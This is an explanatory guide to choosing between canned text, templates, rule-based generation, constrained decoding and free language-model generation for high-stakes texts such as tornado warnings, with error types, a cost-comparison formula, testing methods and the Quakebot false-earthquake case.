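# Templates, constrained decoding or free generation for high-stakes text: how to choose

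## The ways to generate a text, from fixed wording to free writing

Natural language generation is the use of software to write text in a human language. The first commercial system, FoG, went into service in 1992 and wrote weather forecasts, according to Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2024). Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, most attention has gone to large language models, which can write about almost anything on request. Older methods are still used, mainly for texts in which one wrong figure or missing sentence can do harm, such as weather warnings, company earnings reports, medical summaries and legal notices.

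The methods differ in how much of the wording people decide in advance. They range from fixed wording, which people write in full, to free writing, in which a model generates every word.

### One warning, five methods

At 6:28 on the morning of 9 January 2026 the New Orleans office of the National Weather Service (2026), the US government's forecasting agency, issued a tornado warning for part of Mississippi. Cut down to four facts, it looks like this:

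| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agency | National Weather Service New Orleans |
| Place | Central Walthall County, Mississippi |
| End time | 6:45 a.m. |
| Threat level | Tornado, radar indicated |

This is the source record, the data or documents from which software generates a text and against which anyone can check it. In the last field, the National Weather Service writes "radar indicated" when radar shows an existing or developing tornado that nobody has confirmed, and "observed" when there is evidence of a tornado in progress. The five short texts that follow are illustrations, not the agency's own wording.

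Canned text never changes. Software decides only whether to send it.

> Tornado danger in your area. Take shelter now.

Once someone has approved the wording of a fixed storm warning, no new error can get into it. But the reader does not learn where the storm is or how long the warning lasts.

A template is pre-written text with slots, each of which takes one value from the data. Here the slots hold the agency, the place and the end time.

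> NWS New Orleans: Tornado warning for central Walthall County until 6:45 a.m. Take shelter now.

Rule-based generation uses human-readable rules to choose the content and wording. Templates are its simplest form. For this warning, a rule could select a sentence based on the threat level.

> Tornado warning for central Walthall County until 6:45 a.m. Radar shows a possible tornado, not yet confirmed. Take shelter now.

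The real bulletins fit such a rule. The New Orleans and Jackson offices issued 13 of them between 6:28 and 6:57 that morning. All five tagged "observed" include the sentence that reports a tornado on the ground, while none of the six tagged "radar indicated" include it. The other two end a warning.

In constrained decoding, a language model writes the text, but software restricts it to outputs allowed by a grammar, which is a formal description of the permitted texts. The model produces one token at a time, often part of a word, and at each step the software blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted text. For example, a grammar could fix the order of the facts and offer a few sentences for the threat and a few for the advice.

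> Central Walthall County, until 6:45 a.m.: radar indicates a possible tornado. Go to a basement or an inside room on the lowest floor.

If the grammar also lists a sentence for observed tornadoes, the model could have picked that one instead.

Free generation removes the limit. The model receives the record and an instruction, and any word may come next.

> A tornado is on the ground in central Walthall County. If you are in a mobile home, leave it now and get to a solid building. This warning runs until 6:45 a.m.

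This is probably the most useful of the five to someone in a mobile home, but its first sentence goes beyond the record. A good model may well avoid this mistake, but the method doesn't prevent it. None of the safety advice comes from the four fields. A person approved the advice beforehand in the first three texts, while the model supplied it in the last one.

### How rules build a text

Picking a sentence by threat level is a very small case of rule-based generation. A larger system has to choose content, put it in order, choose words and produce grammatical sentences. Reiter shows these steps with a simplified program that reports on someone's driving. Its input is the car's speed each second, with street names and a speed limit of 30.

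The software first finds events in the numbers: two stretches of speeding on King Street, with top speeds of 35 and 33, and one on St Machar Drive, with a top speed of 32. It treats a drop to 30 in the middle of the first stretch as noise. It groups the King Street stretches together, then chooses content, keeping only King Street because the speeding there was longer and faster. A single fact needs no ordering, but a full report opens with praise where it can because drivers then take the rest more seriously. Word choice turns "incidents = 2" into "twice". The final step adds the past tense, the capital letter and the full stop, producing "You sped twice on King Street."

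Any of these steps can mislead a reader even when every number is right. Babytalk, a family of systems for a neonatal intensive care unit, at first selected only sudden changes. One text therefore described an oxygen reading as falling to 8.1 and later "falling" to 9.3, without mentioning the slow rise in between, and users complained that this made no sense. Joining sentences can also mislead. "The nurse gave the baby morphine and the baby vomited" suggests that the morphine caused the vomiting, which the data may not show, so Babytalk joined sentences sparingly.

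When SumTime's developers were building the weather forecast generator, they studied how five human forecasters used "by evening". One meant midnight in 80 of 91 cases, while two others usually meant 6 p.m., so the developers made the software avoid such phrases. Developers can make this kind of fix because the wording is set by a rule they can find and change. But they have to write the rules, and a system with wide scope may need thousands.

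### How a language model builds a text

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Software converts the scores into probabilities, selects a token and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

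*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a worked example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Writing zᵢ for the score of token i, and τ for a setting called temperature, the probability of each token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At a temperature (τ) of 1, this gives 66 per cent for "cat", 24 for "ball" and 10 for "car", so about one random draw in three picks a word other than "cat". A temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" to about 86 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 50. (The paper prints 90 and 46, which do not follow from its formula.) Software can also take the most likely token every time. The same input then always gives the same text, which helps with testing but does not make the text true.

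In the tornado example, the source record is part of the prompt, the text from which the model starts. It affects the output only by shifting these probabilities, which are also shaped by the model's training. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) report a test in which the input conflicted with what the model had learned in training. They used Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from 2024, to turn short lists of facts into sentences. When the facts were true, 2.7 per cent of the texts contained something that the input did not support. When names in the lists were swapped, making the facts false, the figure was 20.9 per cent.

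Some of that jump may be an artefact of the judging. The judge was Llama 3.3 itself, and it also flagged more errors in a rule-based program's output on the false facts, 6.9 per cent against 3.4. Newer models may do better. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model can depart from a record that conflicts with what it learned.

### Data, documents and speech

A template can print only values already stored in named fields, such as those in the tornado record or a table of quarterly sales. Data-to-text generation starts from this kind of input, while text-to-text generation starts from documents or transcribed speech. Reiter finds that rule-based systems are rare in text-to-text generation.

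Note Generator, a product of the British digital health company Babylon, recorded a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribed it and drafted a summary for the medical record, which the doctor then corrected. A transcript has no field for the diagnosis. The diagnosis may be spread over several remarks, or the doctor may only hint at it. Babylon therefore used a language model, adapted with 10,000 past consultations and doctors' summaries of them.

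A model can extract values from a document and insert them into a template. This fixes the wording, but a wrong value will still appear in a well-formed sentence. Data from instruments can also be wrong. Babytalk's sensors sometimes showed a heart rate of zero because they had lost contact with the baby's skin, and a plain template would have printed the zero.

### Errors and gaps

An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the output that the source record does not support. It can still be true. At 6:28 that January morning, the Jackson office of the National Weather Service also issued a warning for a storm near Kokomo. It gave the same position and speed as New Orleans, but its tag was "observed". Jackson's record therefore supported the sentence "A tornado is on the ground", while New Orleans's did not. Three minutes later New Orleans changed its tag, and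 both records supported the sentence.

An omission is information the reader needs that is in the source record but missing from the output. The canned text above omits the end time.

Coverage is the share of real cases for which a system can produce an adequate text. Only four of the morning's 13 bulletins announced a new warning; the rest updated, cancelled or ended an existing one. A system with a template only for new warnings would have covered 31 per cent of the cases, however accurate those four texts were.

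A fallback is what happens to a case that the system does not cover. Often the case goes to a person. For emergency alerts on mobile phones, the FCC, the US communications regulator, requires a phone set to a language without a template to show the alert in English (*Required Multilingual Wireless Emergency Alert Templates*, 2025).

### The dispute over templates

For years researchers considered templates inferior to "real" language generation. In the 1995 workshop paper *NLG vs. Templates*, Reiter argued that systems with linguistic knowledge were easier to maintain and produced better text. For example, moving the date to the front of every sentence takes one change in such a system but may mean rewriting many templates. He conceded that nearly all working software used templates anyway, and that the alternative was often not worth its cost. Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune replied in *Real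 vs. template-based natural language generation* that both kinds of system can in principle produce the same texts, and that newer templates contained grammar of their own, so the two kinds could no longer be sharply distinguished. Reiter (2016) later replaced the two categories with five levels of sophistication, from filling in blanks to composing whole documents.

The effort of writing rules has since become less of an obstacle, because language models can write them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a model write a rule-based program. The program's texts scored higher on two automatic quality measures than those the same model wrote directly. In the later experiment by Lango and Dušek, several models designed, coded and tested such a program together. Human experts checked 100 of its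 texts and found no unsupported facts and six omissions. Llama 3.3, writing freely from the same data, also omitted something from six texts, and added major unsupported facts to five. A hundred texts is a small sample, and the automatic judge flagged additions in 2.9 per cent of the program's output on the full test set. The finished program runs without a language model, and two software engineers took under ten seconds on average to find the line of code behind a given word.

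### Choosing part by part

Few texts need one method throughout. In their short overview of the field, *Natural Language Generation* (2025), van Miltenburg and Lin saw no clear way to guarantee text that is both fluent and entirely factual, which is a reason to choose a method separately for each part of a text. *Mixing representation levels* proposes using ready-made text wherever possible and full generation only where strictly necessary.

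In a hybrid system, a model makes some choices and fixed software controls the rest of the text. For example, rules can select the facts while a model phrases them, or a model can fill one slot in a template. In Facebook's system for answering weather questions, which Reiter describes, a model wrote the reply, a tool checked it, and the system switched to a rule-based reply if the tool found a possible error.

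For the Walthall County warning, the agency, place and end time can fill slots in a template, a rule can pick the sentence about the threat, and the shelter advice can be fixed wording. A model might still be useful if a resident writes back to ask whether a particular school is inside the warned area. Answering would require the area's boundary, which the four-field record does not contain.

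## Setting the requirements: what an error costs and how many cases must be covered

A wrong end time in the Walthall County warning could lead someone to leave shelter too early, whichever method produced the text. The people choosing a method can therefore start by working out the harm that an error in each statement could cause, and the harm of sending no warning at all.

### Listing the statements

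Reiter recommends starting from 10 to 20 texts that experts have written for real inputs, and tagging each sentence with the source of its content. In Reiter's example, a short stock market report, "The FTSE rose by 20 points yesterday" comes straight from the data. The statement that energy shares drove the rise is an insight, which software has to work out. Rising oil prices are background, since the share data do not contain them. A remark that investors are happy has no available source, and the disclaimer about past performance is static text. Developers then remove any content the system has no source for, such as the remark about investors, because keeping it would require the system to make an unsupported statement. They agree the remaining texts with the client.

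For high-stakes text, the list should also show who acts on each statement, how quickly they act, and whether anyone can reverse an error. The list below is for the tornado warning, which the agency issued 17 minutes before it was due to expire.

| Statement | Source | Who acts on it, and when | Can anyone reverse an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Data | Readers deciding whether to trust the message, at once | Usually, with a correction |
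| Place | Data | People in and near the county, within minutes | Not once the storm arrives |
| End time | Data | People in shelter, around 6:45 | Only with a new message before they leave |
| Threat level | Data, worded by a rule | Readers judging how urgent it is, within minutes | Sometimes, with an update |
| Shelter advice | Static | People in the warned area, at once | No |

There are often hundreds or thousands of unusual cases, and twenty sample texts will not show them. Reiter suggests asking experts about them directly. For each one, someone has to decide whether the system must handle it or may pass it to a person. When a few doctors tried Note Generator, they mostly went back to writing their own notes in difficult consultations, such as when a patient had several problems or was not telling the truth. Reiter considers that acceptable, though not ideal.

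Users cannot fill in the whole list. A doctor may not know how likely a lawsuit is, so Reiter advises consulting managers and legal and risk specialists too. Air Canada faced this kind of cost when its chatbot gave wrong fare information and a court made the airline honour it.

The list also helps to rank the requirements. In a lecture on software that reports election results, Reiter (2024) ranked safety first and accuracy second, and considered a few non-critical errors tolerable. Content ranked lower because readers with special interests can look elsewhere. It would rank much higher for a tornado warning, because readers have little time to look elsewhere.

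### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in the tornado warning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The end time reads 5:45 instead of 6:45 | Severe: readers think the warning is over |
| Unsupported statement | "A tornado is on the ground", when radar only indicates one | Usually ordinary: readers should take shelter anyway |
| Omission | The text leaves out the end time | Usually ordinary: readers may shelter for too long |
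| Misleading wording | The text opens with "not yet confirmed" | Severe if readers wait for confirmation |
| Text not sent | No template fits, and nobody writes the warning | Severe |

Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. It depends on the reader as well as the type of error. In 2023 Reiter gave ChatGPT weather data with wind speeds of 9 to 12 and no unit. The speeds were in miles per hour, but ChatGPT's forecast gave them in km/h. This error hardly matters to someone planning a walk. But some maintenance on offshore oil rigs is safe only when the wind is below 10 mph, and a crew that read "12 km/h", about 7.5 mph, would think it could start.

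Misleading wording, like the sentence that seemed to blame morphine for a baby's vomiting, is hard to catch because it would pass a check of each fact against the source record.

Omissions should be counted separately from incorrect statements, because a reader can't spot them from the text alone. Reiter reports that when doctors corrected Note Generator's drafts in a 2022 evaluation, they found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions per draft. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still omit information. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), 23 of 174 model answers to mental health questions about medication left out something important, and 19 contained a hallucination.

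A text that nobody sends is easier still to overlook. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas set out a method of hazard analysis, the branch of safety engineering that looks for ways in which a system can cause harm. They list four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

- not taking it
- taking it
- taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopping it too soon or continuing it for too long.

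The main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are dangerous if they fail on landing or come on during take-off. A tornado warning can go wrong in all four ways: it can be missing, wrong or late, or it can expire before the storm ends. Proofreading finished texts will not reveal that a warning was missing or late.

For severity, an organisation can borrow an existing scale. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, an NHS mental health trust in England, grades the harm that its software could do to patients. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) includes these grades for physical harm:

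| Harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury, quick recovery expected | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury, slow recovery expected | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury, quick recovery expected | Minor | Significant |

Staff combine the grade with a likelihood to get a risk score from 1 to 5. For a hazard that "could occur" but usually will not, major harm scores 3, which the trust accepts only if reducing the risk further is impractical. Catastrophic harm scores 4, which the trust classes as unacceptable. The procedure follows a national standard, NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The standard is under review, and a consultation on it closed in September 2026.

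### The comparison formula

Suppose a template system covers some cases and leaves the rest to a fallback, while a model writes a text for every case. The template is better, in the sense of costing less on average, when

c·t·s + (1 − c)·f < m·s

where

- c is coverage, the share of cases that the template can handle
- t is the template's error rate, the share of its texts that contain an error
- m is the model's error rate
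- s is the mean severity, the average cost of an error
- f is the fallback cost, the average cost of a case that the template does not cover, including staff time, delay and any harm from silence.

The left side is the average cost per case with the template, and the right side is the average cost with the model.

Here is an example with invented figures. The template covers 90 per cent of cases (c = 0.9) and makes an error in 0.02 per cent of its texts, while the model makes an error in 0.5 per cent. One error in ten is severe and costs 1,000 units, and the others cost 1 unit each, so the average cost of an error is s = 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9 units.

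In 10,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors, which cost about 5,045 units. The template covers 9,000 of those cases with an average of 1.8 errors in total, which cost about 182 units. This is 4,863 units less than the model's errors cost, or about 4.9 units for each of the 1,000 uncovered cases. The template is therefore better if an uncovered case costs less than 4.9 units.

Suppose a new model makes errors in only 0.02 per cent of its texts. Its two errors cost about 202 units, and the difference shrinks to 20 units. The template is then better only if an uncovered case costs less than about 0.02 units, so the fallback must cost almost nothing.

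The same sums for other values give these thresholds for f, in units per uncovered case:

| Model error rate | Coverage 50% | Coverage 90% | Coverage 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 8.1 |
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, the two error rates are equal, so coverage doesn't affect the threshold. The threshold is then m·s, the expected cost of letting the model write one text.

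A choice based on last year's error rates may therefore be wrong today. The organisation has to measure both rates on its own cases, and measure the model's rate again for each new version of the model.

The answer depends just as much on the harm done by silence or delay. If a clerk can write the missing text an hour later with little harm, f may be well under 4.9 units. If the missing text is a tornado warning, silence could do as much harm as a severe error, 1,000 units, and the template would be worse everywhere in the table. But an organisation can lower f, for example by sending a canned warning that at least tells people to take shelter. It can also use the model as the fallback, and then the choice depends only on whether the template or the model makes fewer errors on the cases that the template covers.

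The formula also assumes that the model always produces a text. If it declined 2 per cent of cases, and each of those also cost f, the threshold in the first example would rise from 4.9 to about 6.1 units.

Researchers have studied a similar trade-off since the 1970s, under the name "reject option". Under Chow's rule, which *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes, software makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough, given how serious an error would be. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) sets out two ways to state the goal, and either would work as a written requirement. A team can fix the coverage, for example at 95 per cent of cases, and minimise errors. Or it can fix the error rate, for example at one text in 10,000, and maximise coverage.

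Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, apply the same reasoning to single questions. A correct answer earns 1 unit, a wrong one costs L, and an unnecessary refusal costs C. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering is worth p − (1 − p)·L on average. That is at least as good as refusing when

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L)

With C = 2, the main setting, and a penalty of 1,000 units for an error, answering is better only if the answer is at least 99.7 per cent likely to be correct. If the penalty is only 1 unit, answering is always better. A single error rate for the whole system does not show this difference between cases.

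They also tested 20 models and found that higher accuracy did not reliably lead to a higher score when some errors were penalised more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 per cent of the questions that had an answer, compared with 61 per cent for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. A model's accuracy ranking is therefore a poor guide to m·s.

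### Rare disasters

In the worked example, severe errors account for 100 of the 100.9 units of mean severity. If instead one error in 10,000 had a severity of a million units and the rest had a severity of 1 unit each, the mean would still be about 101. The formula would therefore give almost the same answer for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Reiter makes a similar point about quality scores. Four short forecasts with readability scores of 9, 9, 4 and 10 average 8, although one of them contains the phrase "a moderate day with dry temperatures". A requirement can set a minimum for every text as well as an average.

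The method in the *STPA Handbook* deals only with the worst case. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. On that view, "the warning names the wrong county" belongs on the list even if a person reviews the warnings. They also describe the circumstances of each unsafe action. For a warning system, an entry might read, "The software sends the tornado warning more than a minute after the forecaster approves it, while the storm is moving towards a town." This leads directly to the requirement that the software must send the warning within a minute of approval.

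Limits like this work best as pass-or-fail conditions. A candidate that breaks one should fail, even if its average cost is low. But worst-case analysis cannot replace the formula, because sending a wrong warning and sending no warning are both on the list of unsafe actions. A stricter check against wrong warnings will also block some correct ones, so someone still has to weigh the two errors against each other.

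### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

If a template applies the wrong time zone, every text that uses it will be wrong. People expect a model's errors to be more scattered. Suppose both systems average two errors in 10,000 texts. If the model's errors are independent, a batch of 10,000 texts will nearly always contain between zero and seven. If the template's errors come from faults that each spoil 1,000 texts, then on average 499 batches in 500 will have no errors and the other will have 1,000.

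The formula treats the two systems as equal, which is right only if the thousandth error is as serious as the first. It may not be on the NHS trust's scale, which grades harm to several patients higher than the same harm to one. On the other hand, people are more likely to notice a thousand identical errors, and one correction to the template stops them all, whereas scattered errors have to be found one by one.

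Model errors also tend to occur together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using different models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

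In the 1980s Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people to the same specification would fail independently, and found that they did not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment in which 48 programs written by AI coding agents also had substantial shared failures. In another experiment it describes, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

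All these experiments gave several models or programs the same problem. They are evidence against relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, but they do not measure how often one model repeats an error across different source records. It may well do so whenever the same trigger returns, such as a record that conflicts with its training. For either kind of system, the requirements should limit how many texts a single fault can spoil before someone stops it.

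### Who sets the weights

The 1,000 units for a severe error are a judgment, and another team might choose 100 or 10,000. Rearranging the formula shows what the judgment comes down to. The template is better when

f/s < (m − c·t)/(1 − c)

With the original figures, the right side is 0.048, so the template is better if about 21 uncovered cases together do less harm than one average error. With the improved model, the number of uncovered cases is 5,000. People may find it easier to compare harms this way than to assign a value to each kind.

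Lei and colleagues also used comparisons to rate how serious a failure would be. Judges saw four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model then turned their choices into a scale. The judges were language models, with people checking a selection, so an organisation should repeat the exercise with its own experts.

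Carmakers derive a hazard's safety level from ratings of its severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver can avoid harm). The rules for combining the ratings are fixed, but the ratings themselves are judgments, and one wrong rating can change the level. In *SAFARI* (2026), language models that attempted this analysis often misjudged controllability. A similar question for generated text is whether readers can notice an error and have time to check it. An investor can look up a suspicious figure in the company's accounts, but someone in Walthall County with 17 minutes of warning probably can't check the end time.

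Before arguing over the weight of a severe error, it helps to try several. In the first example, weights of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units give thresholds of about 0.5, 4.9 and 48 units per uncovered case. If the fallback is weighted at 0.2 units, the template is better at all three error weights, so the team doesn't need to agree on one. If the fallback is weighted at 10, the choice depends on the error weight, and the people who will answer for the harm should set it.

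## Writing and testing a template system

In the comparison formula, coverage and the template's error rate depend on how well people build the template system. The tornado warning is a small enough example to show the whole process, from collecting cases to deciding when the software must not generate a warning.

### Collecting cases and choosing sentences

In *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?*, Reiter says that on most of his applied projects the team could not get a good collection of existing sample texts, and often made do with fewer than ten examples that clients or colleagues wrote on request. Existing texts can also be poor models, because writers in a hurry produce texts that readers dislike. So after experts have corrected the first set of rules, Reiter also shows the results to users.

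For warnings, real cases are easier to find than good texts, because the agency's past bulletins are available. The team needs both ordinary cases and awkward ones, such as a warning that runs past midnight or one that the agency withdraws.

The team then writes down the condition that selects each sentence:

| Sentence | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tornado warning for [place] until [end time]. | The warning is in force |
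| Radar shows a possible tornado, not yet confirmed. | In force, and the threat level is "radar indicated" |
| A tornado is on the ground. | In force, and the threat level is "observed" |
| Take shelter now. | In force |
| The tornado warning for [place] has ended. | The warning has expired or the agency has cancelled it |

Every warning in force should contain exactly one of the two threat sentences. If the agency added a third threat level, neither sentence's condition would hold for warnings at that level, and the software would have to stop rather than pick the nearest match.

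The people responsible for the text approve each sentence, and they should see it with the longest and shortest values in its slots. Sometimes an outside body sets the wording, as the FCC has done for some emergency alerts. A record of who approved each sentence and when will help whoever has to review it later.

### Slots, grammar and refusal

Each slot needs a type, a permitted range and a rule for handling missing or out-of-range values. The limits below are examples.

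| Slot | Type | Permitted values | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Name from a list | Offices that issue warnings | Refuse |
| Place | Name from a list | Counties, or parts of them, that the issuing office covers | Refuse |
| End time | Date, time and time zone | 1 to 60 minutes after issue | Send the canned warning and call a forecaster |
| Threat level | Code | "Radar indicated" or "observed" | Leave out the threat sentence and call a forecaster |

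The software must also distinguish "missing" from "zero", as with the loose heart sensors in the neonatal unit.

Some words in a template depend on the value in the slot. One county "is" under a warning and two "are", and English needs "an increase" but "a rise". Existing software can handle much of this. RosaeNLG, a template tool created by Stoecklé, supports English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. A team can also avoid the problem by replacing the sentence with a label and a value, as in "Counties affected: 1", where the wording stays the same whatever the number.

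Refusal rules cover every case that the slot table does not. The system should refuse to write when no template fits, when two templates fit, when two fields contradict each other or when the record is too old. Every refusal has to start the fallback at once, so the slot table specifies a canned warning when only the end time is bad.

### Testing every branch

Each independent yes/no condition doubles the number of branches, the paths that the software can take through its rules. Twelve conditions give 2¹² = 4,096 branches. Software can generate a text for each branch in moments, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each text can read them all in about 34 hours. Thirty conditions give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 branches, which would take about a thousand years to read at the same speed without a break.

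Exhaustive testing works for the smaller system because changing a slot value affects only the words in that slot. Someone who has checked the sentence for Walthall County needs to check little more than the name and grammar for the next county. When a language model writes freely, a new county name can change the wording anywhere in the text, so one good output is much weaker evidence that the next will be good.

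Even 4,096 correct branches do not cover every possible record, because the end time alone can take 1,440 values in a day. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends reducing such values to a few distinct ones. For the end time, a tester could try the minute of issue, 1 minute later, 60 minutes later, 61 minutes later, a time past midnight and a blank. Once the system is running, a range check rejects values outside the limits, so live values stay within the ranges the team has tested.

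Somebody also has to know the right output for every test. Kuhn and colleagues call this the most glaring problem, since a thousand test inputs are of little use without a thousand expected results. Software can do part of the checking through assertions, which are conditions that every output must meet. For example, no slot may be empty, both threat sentences may never appear together, and "has ended" may never appear with "Take shelter now". In one set of tests on smart cards, assertions found 80 to 90 per cent of the errors.

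The first full reading takes the most work. After that, software can compare all 4,096 texts with the approved versions whenever someone edits a rule, and people need to read only the ones that changed.

A system with thirty conditions may also be easier to test than it looks. If the document has three paragraphs, and each depends on its own ten conditions, there are only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 different paragraphs to read. This works only if no paragraph's wording depends on another's content.

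### Testing pairs of conditions

Where the conditions cannot be separated, pairwise testing is a partial remedy. The tester chooses a small set of cases in which every pair of conditions takes every combination of values at least once. Three yes/no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Tornado observed? | Update to an earlier warning? | More than one county? |
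|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but no test has three yeses. If each yes makes the text longer, and only all three together push it past the length limit of a phone message, these tests would miss the fault.

The number of tests grows very slowly. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for k yes/no conditions. It is the smallest n for which

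C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. With n = 7 the left side is 15, so seven tests are enough for twelve conditions. With n = 8 it is 35, so eight are enough for thirty.

Eight texts is a tiny sample of a billion, and its usefulness depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a typical fault. Kuhn and colleagues report that in one NASA database application, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and combinations of up to three for 98 per cent. Across the kinds of software they studied, which included medical devices, a web browser and a server, no failure needed a combination of more than six values. But they warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more, which they consider too many for critical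 software.

Testing larger combinations costs more, though far less than testing everything. These are the figures from Lawrence and colleagues for twelve conditions:

| Combinations covered | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 7 |
| Every three | 15 |
| Every four | 24 |
| Every five | at most 64 |
| Every six | at most 128 |
| All twelve | 4,096 |

With twelve conditions, there is little reason to stop before the last row. With thirty, it is sensible to cover every combination of four to six conditions, although NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect. None of the programs behind these figures generated text. Faults that involve several conditions may be more common in documents, because any sentence can contradict any other.

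### Quakebot: correct rules, wrong data

On 21 June 2017 the website of the *Los Angeles Times* reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. The story came from Quakebot, a program that copied values from US Geological Survey (USGS) email alerts into a pre-written template. The story went online at 4:52 p.m., a minute after the alert, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017).

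Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the location of the 1925 earthquake in a historical database. The USGS web pages showed the correction properly, but the agency's email system changed the year to 2025 and sent the record as a new event. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) gives the date on the alert as 29 June 2025, eight years in the future.

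Quakebot processed the record as its rules required. A date check that rejected any earthquake in the future or more than an hour in the past would have stopped the story.

It is unclear whether an editor saw the story first. In *No LA Earthquake* (iMediaEthics, 2017), a spokesperson for the newspaper said that an editor reviewed every Quakebot post before publication. But Business Insider's earlier article *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, based on an interview with the journalist who built the program, says that stories about smaller earthquakes went to the copy desk, while one about a magnitude 6.0 in Los Angeles went live automatically. The one-minute gap fits the second account better. Such a rule saves time when speed matters most, but it also removes review from the stories that would cause the most alarm if they were false.

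Accounts of the correction differ too. The newspaper's log records the first correction at 4:55, three minutes after publication, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* says the retraction took 20 minutes. USGS emailed its subscribers a correction after about an hour, and later began having a person confirm such alerts.

A date check doesn't catch a false record that looks normal. On 4 December 2025 the USGS early warning system sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *Updates ShakeAlert False Alert M5.9 Earthquake near Carson City, NV* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Faulty communications had corrupted the readings from three, one had malfunctioned, and one had picked up local noise in a city. The system's safeguards against false signals did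 not stop the alert, and nothing in the alert would have caused a template to reject it.

A template system can check its source again after publishing. In March 2026, the *Sacramento Bee*'s earthquake program reported several California earthquakes that had not happened, after USGS's automated system issued false notices. USGS quickly withdrew the notices, but SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found the newspaper's posts still online, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed. The program evidently had no working rule for handling withdrawn notices.

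### Forced cases, stale wording and rules that clash

That same week, the newspaper's wildfire program reported a fire in Ventura County, California, that did not exist. The newspaper blamed a system error involving data from the National Interagency Fire Center. According to SFist, the program appears to have treated a 500-acre fire in Valencia County, New Mexico, as one in Ventura County. The program should have produced no text, because a New Mexico fire doesn't fit a template for California fires. Checking the county against the state, or against the fire's coordinates, would probably have caught the mismatch.

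Approved wording can become wrong when safety advice changes, agencies merge or phone numbers stop working. Branch tests do not catch this, because they compare each text with the approved version, which is itself out of date. One remedy is to give every sentence a review date and have the software warn the sentence's owner when that date passes.

Rules can also be correct separately and wrong together. Suppose one rule prints "Take shelter now" for every tornado bulletin, and a colleague later adds a rule for cancelled warnings. The system would then produce this:

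> The tornado warning for central Walthall County has ended. Take shelter now.

Reiter describes this as a general maintenance problem. It can be hard to work out which rule to change, and the change may break another rule. Writing rules for individual facts is often straightforward, but making any selection of facts read as one coherent text is hard, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

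### Rules written by language models

Both experiments in which language models wrote a rule-based program used WebNLG, a public dataset that pairs three-part facts, such as (Mozart, birthplace, Salzburg), with sentences that express them.

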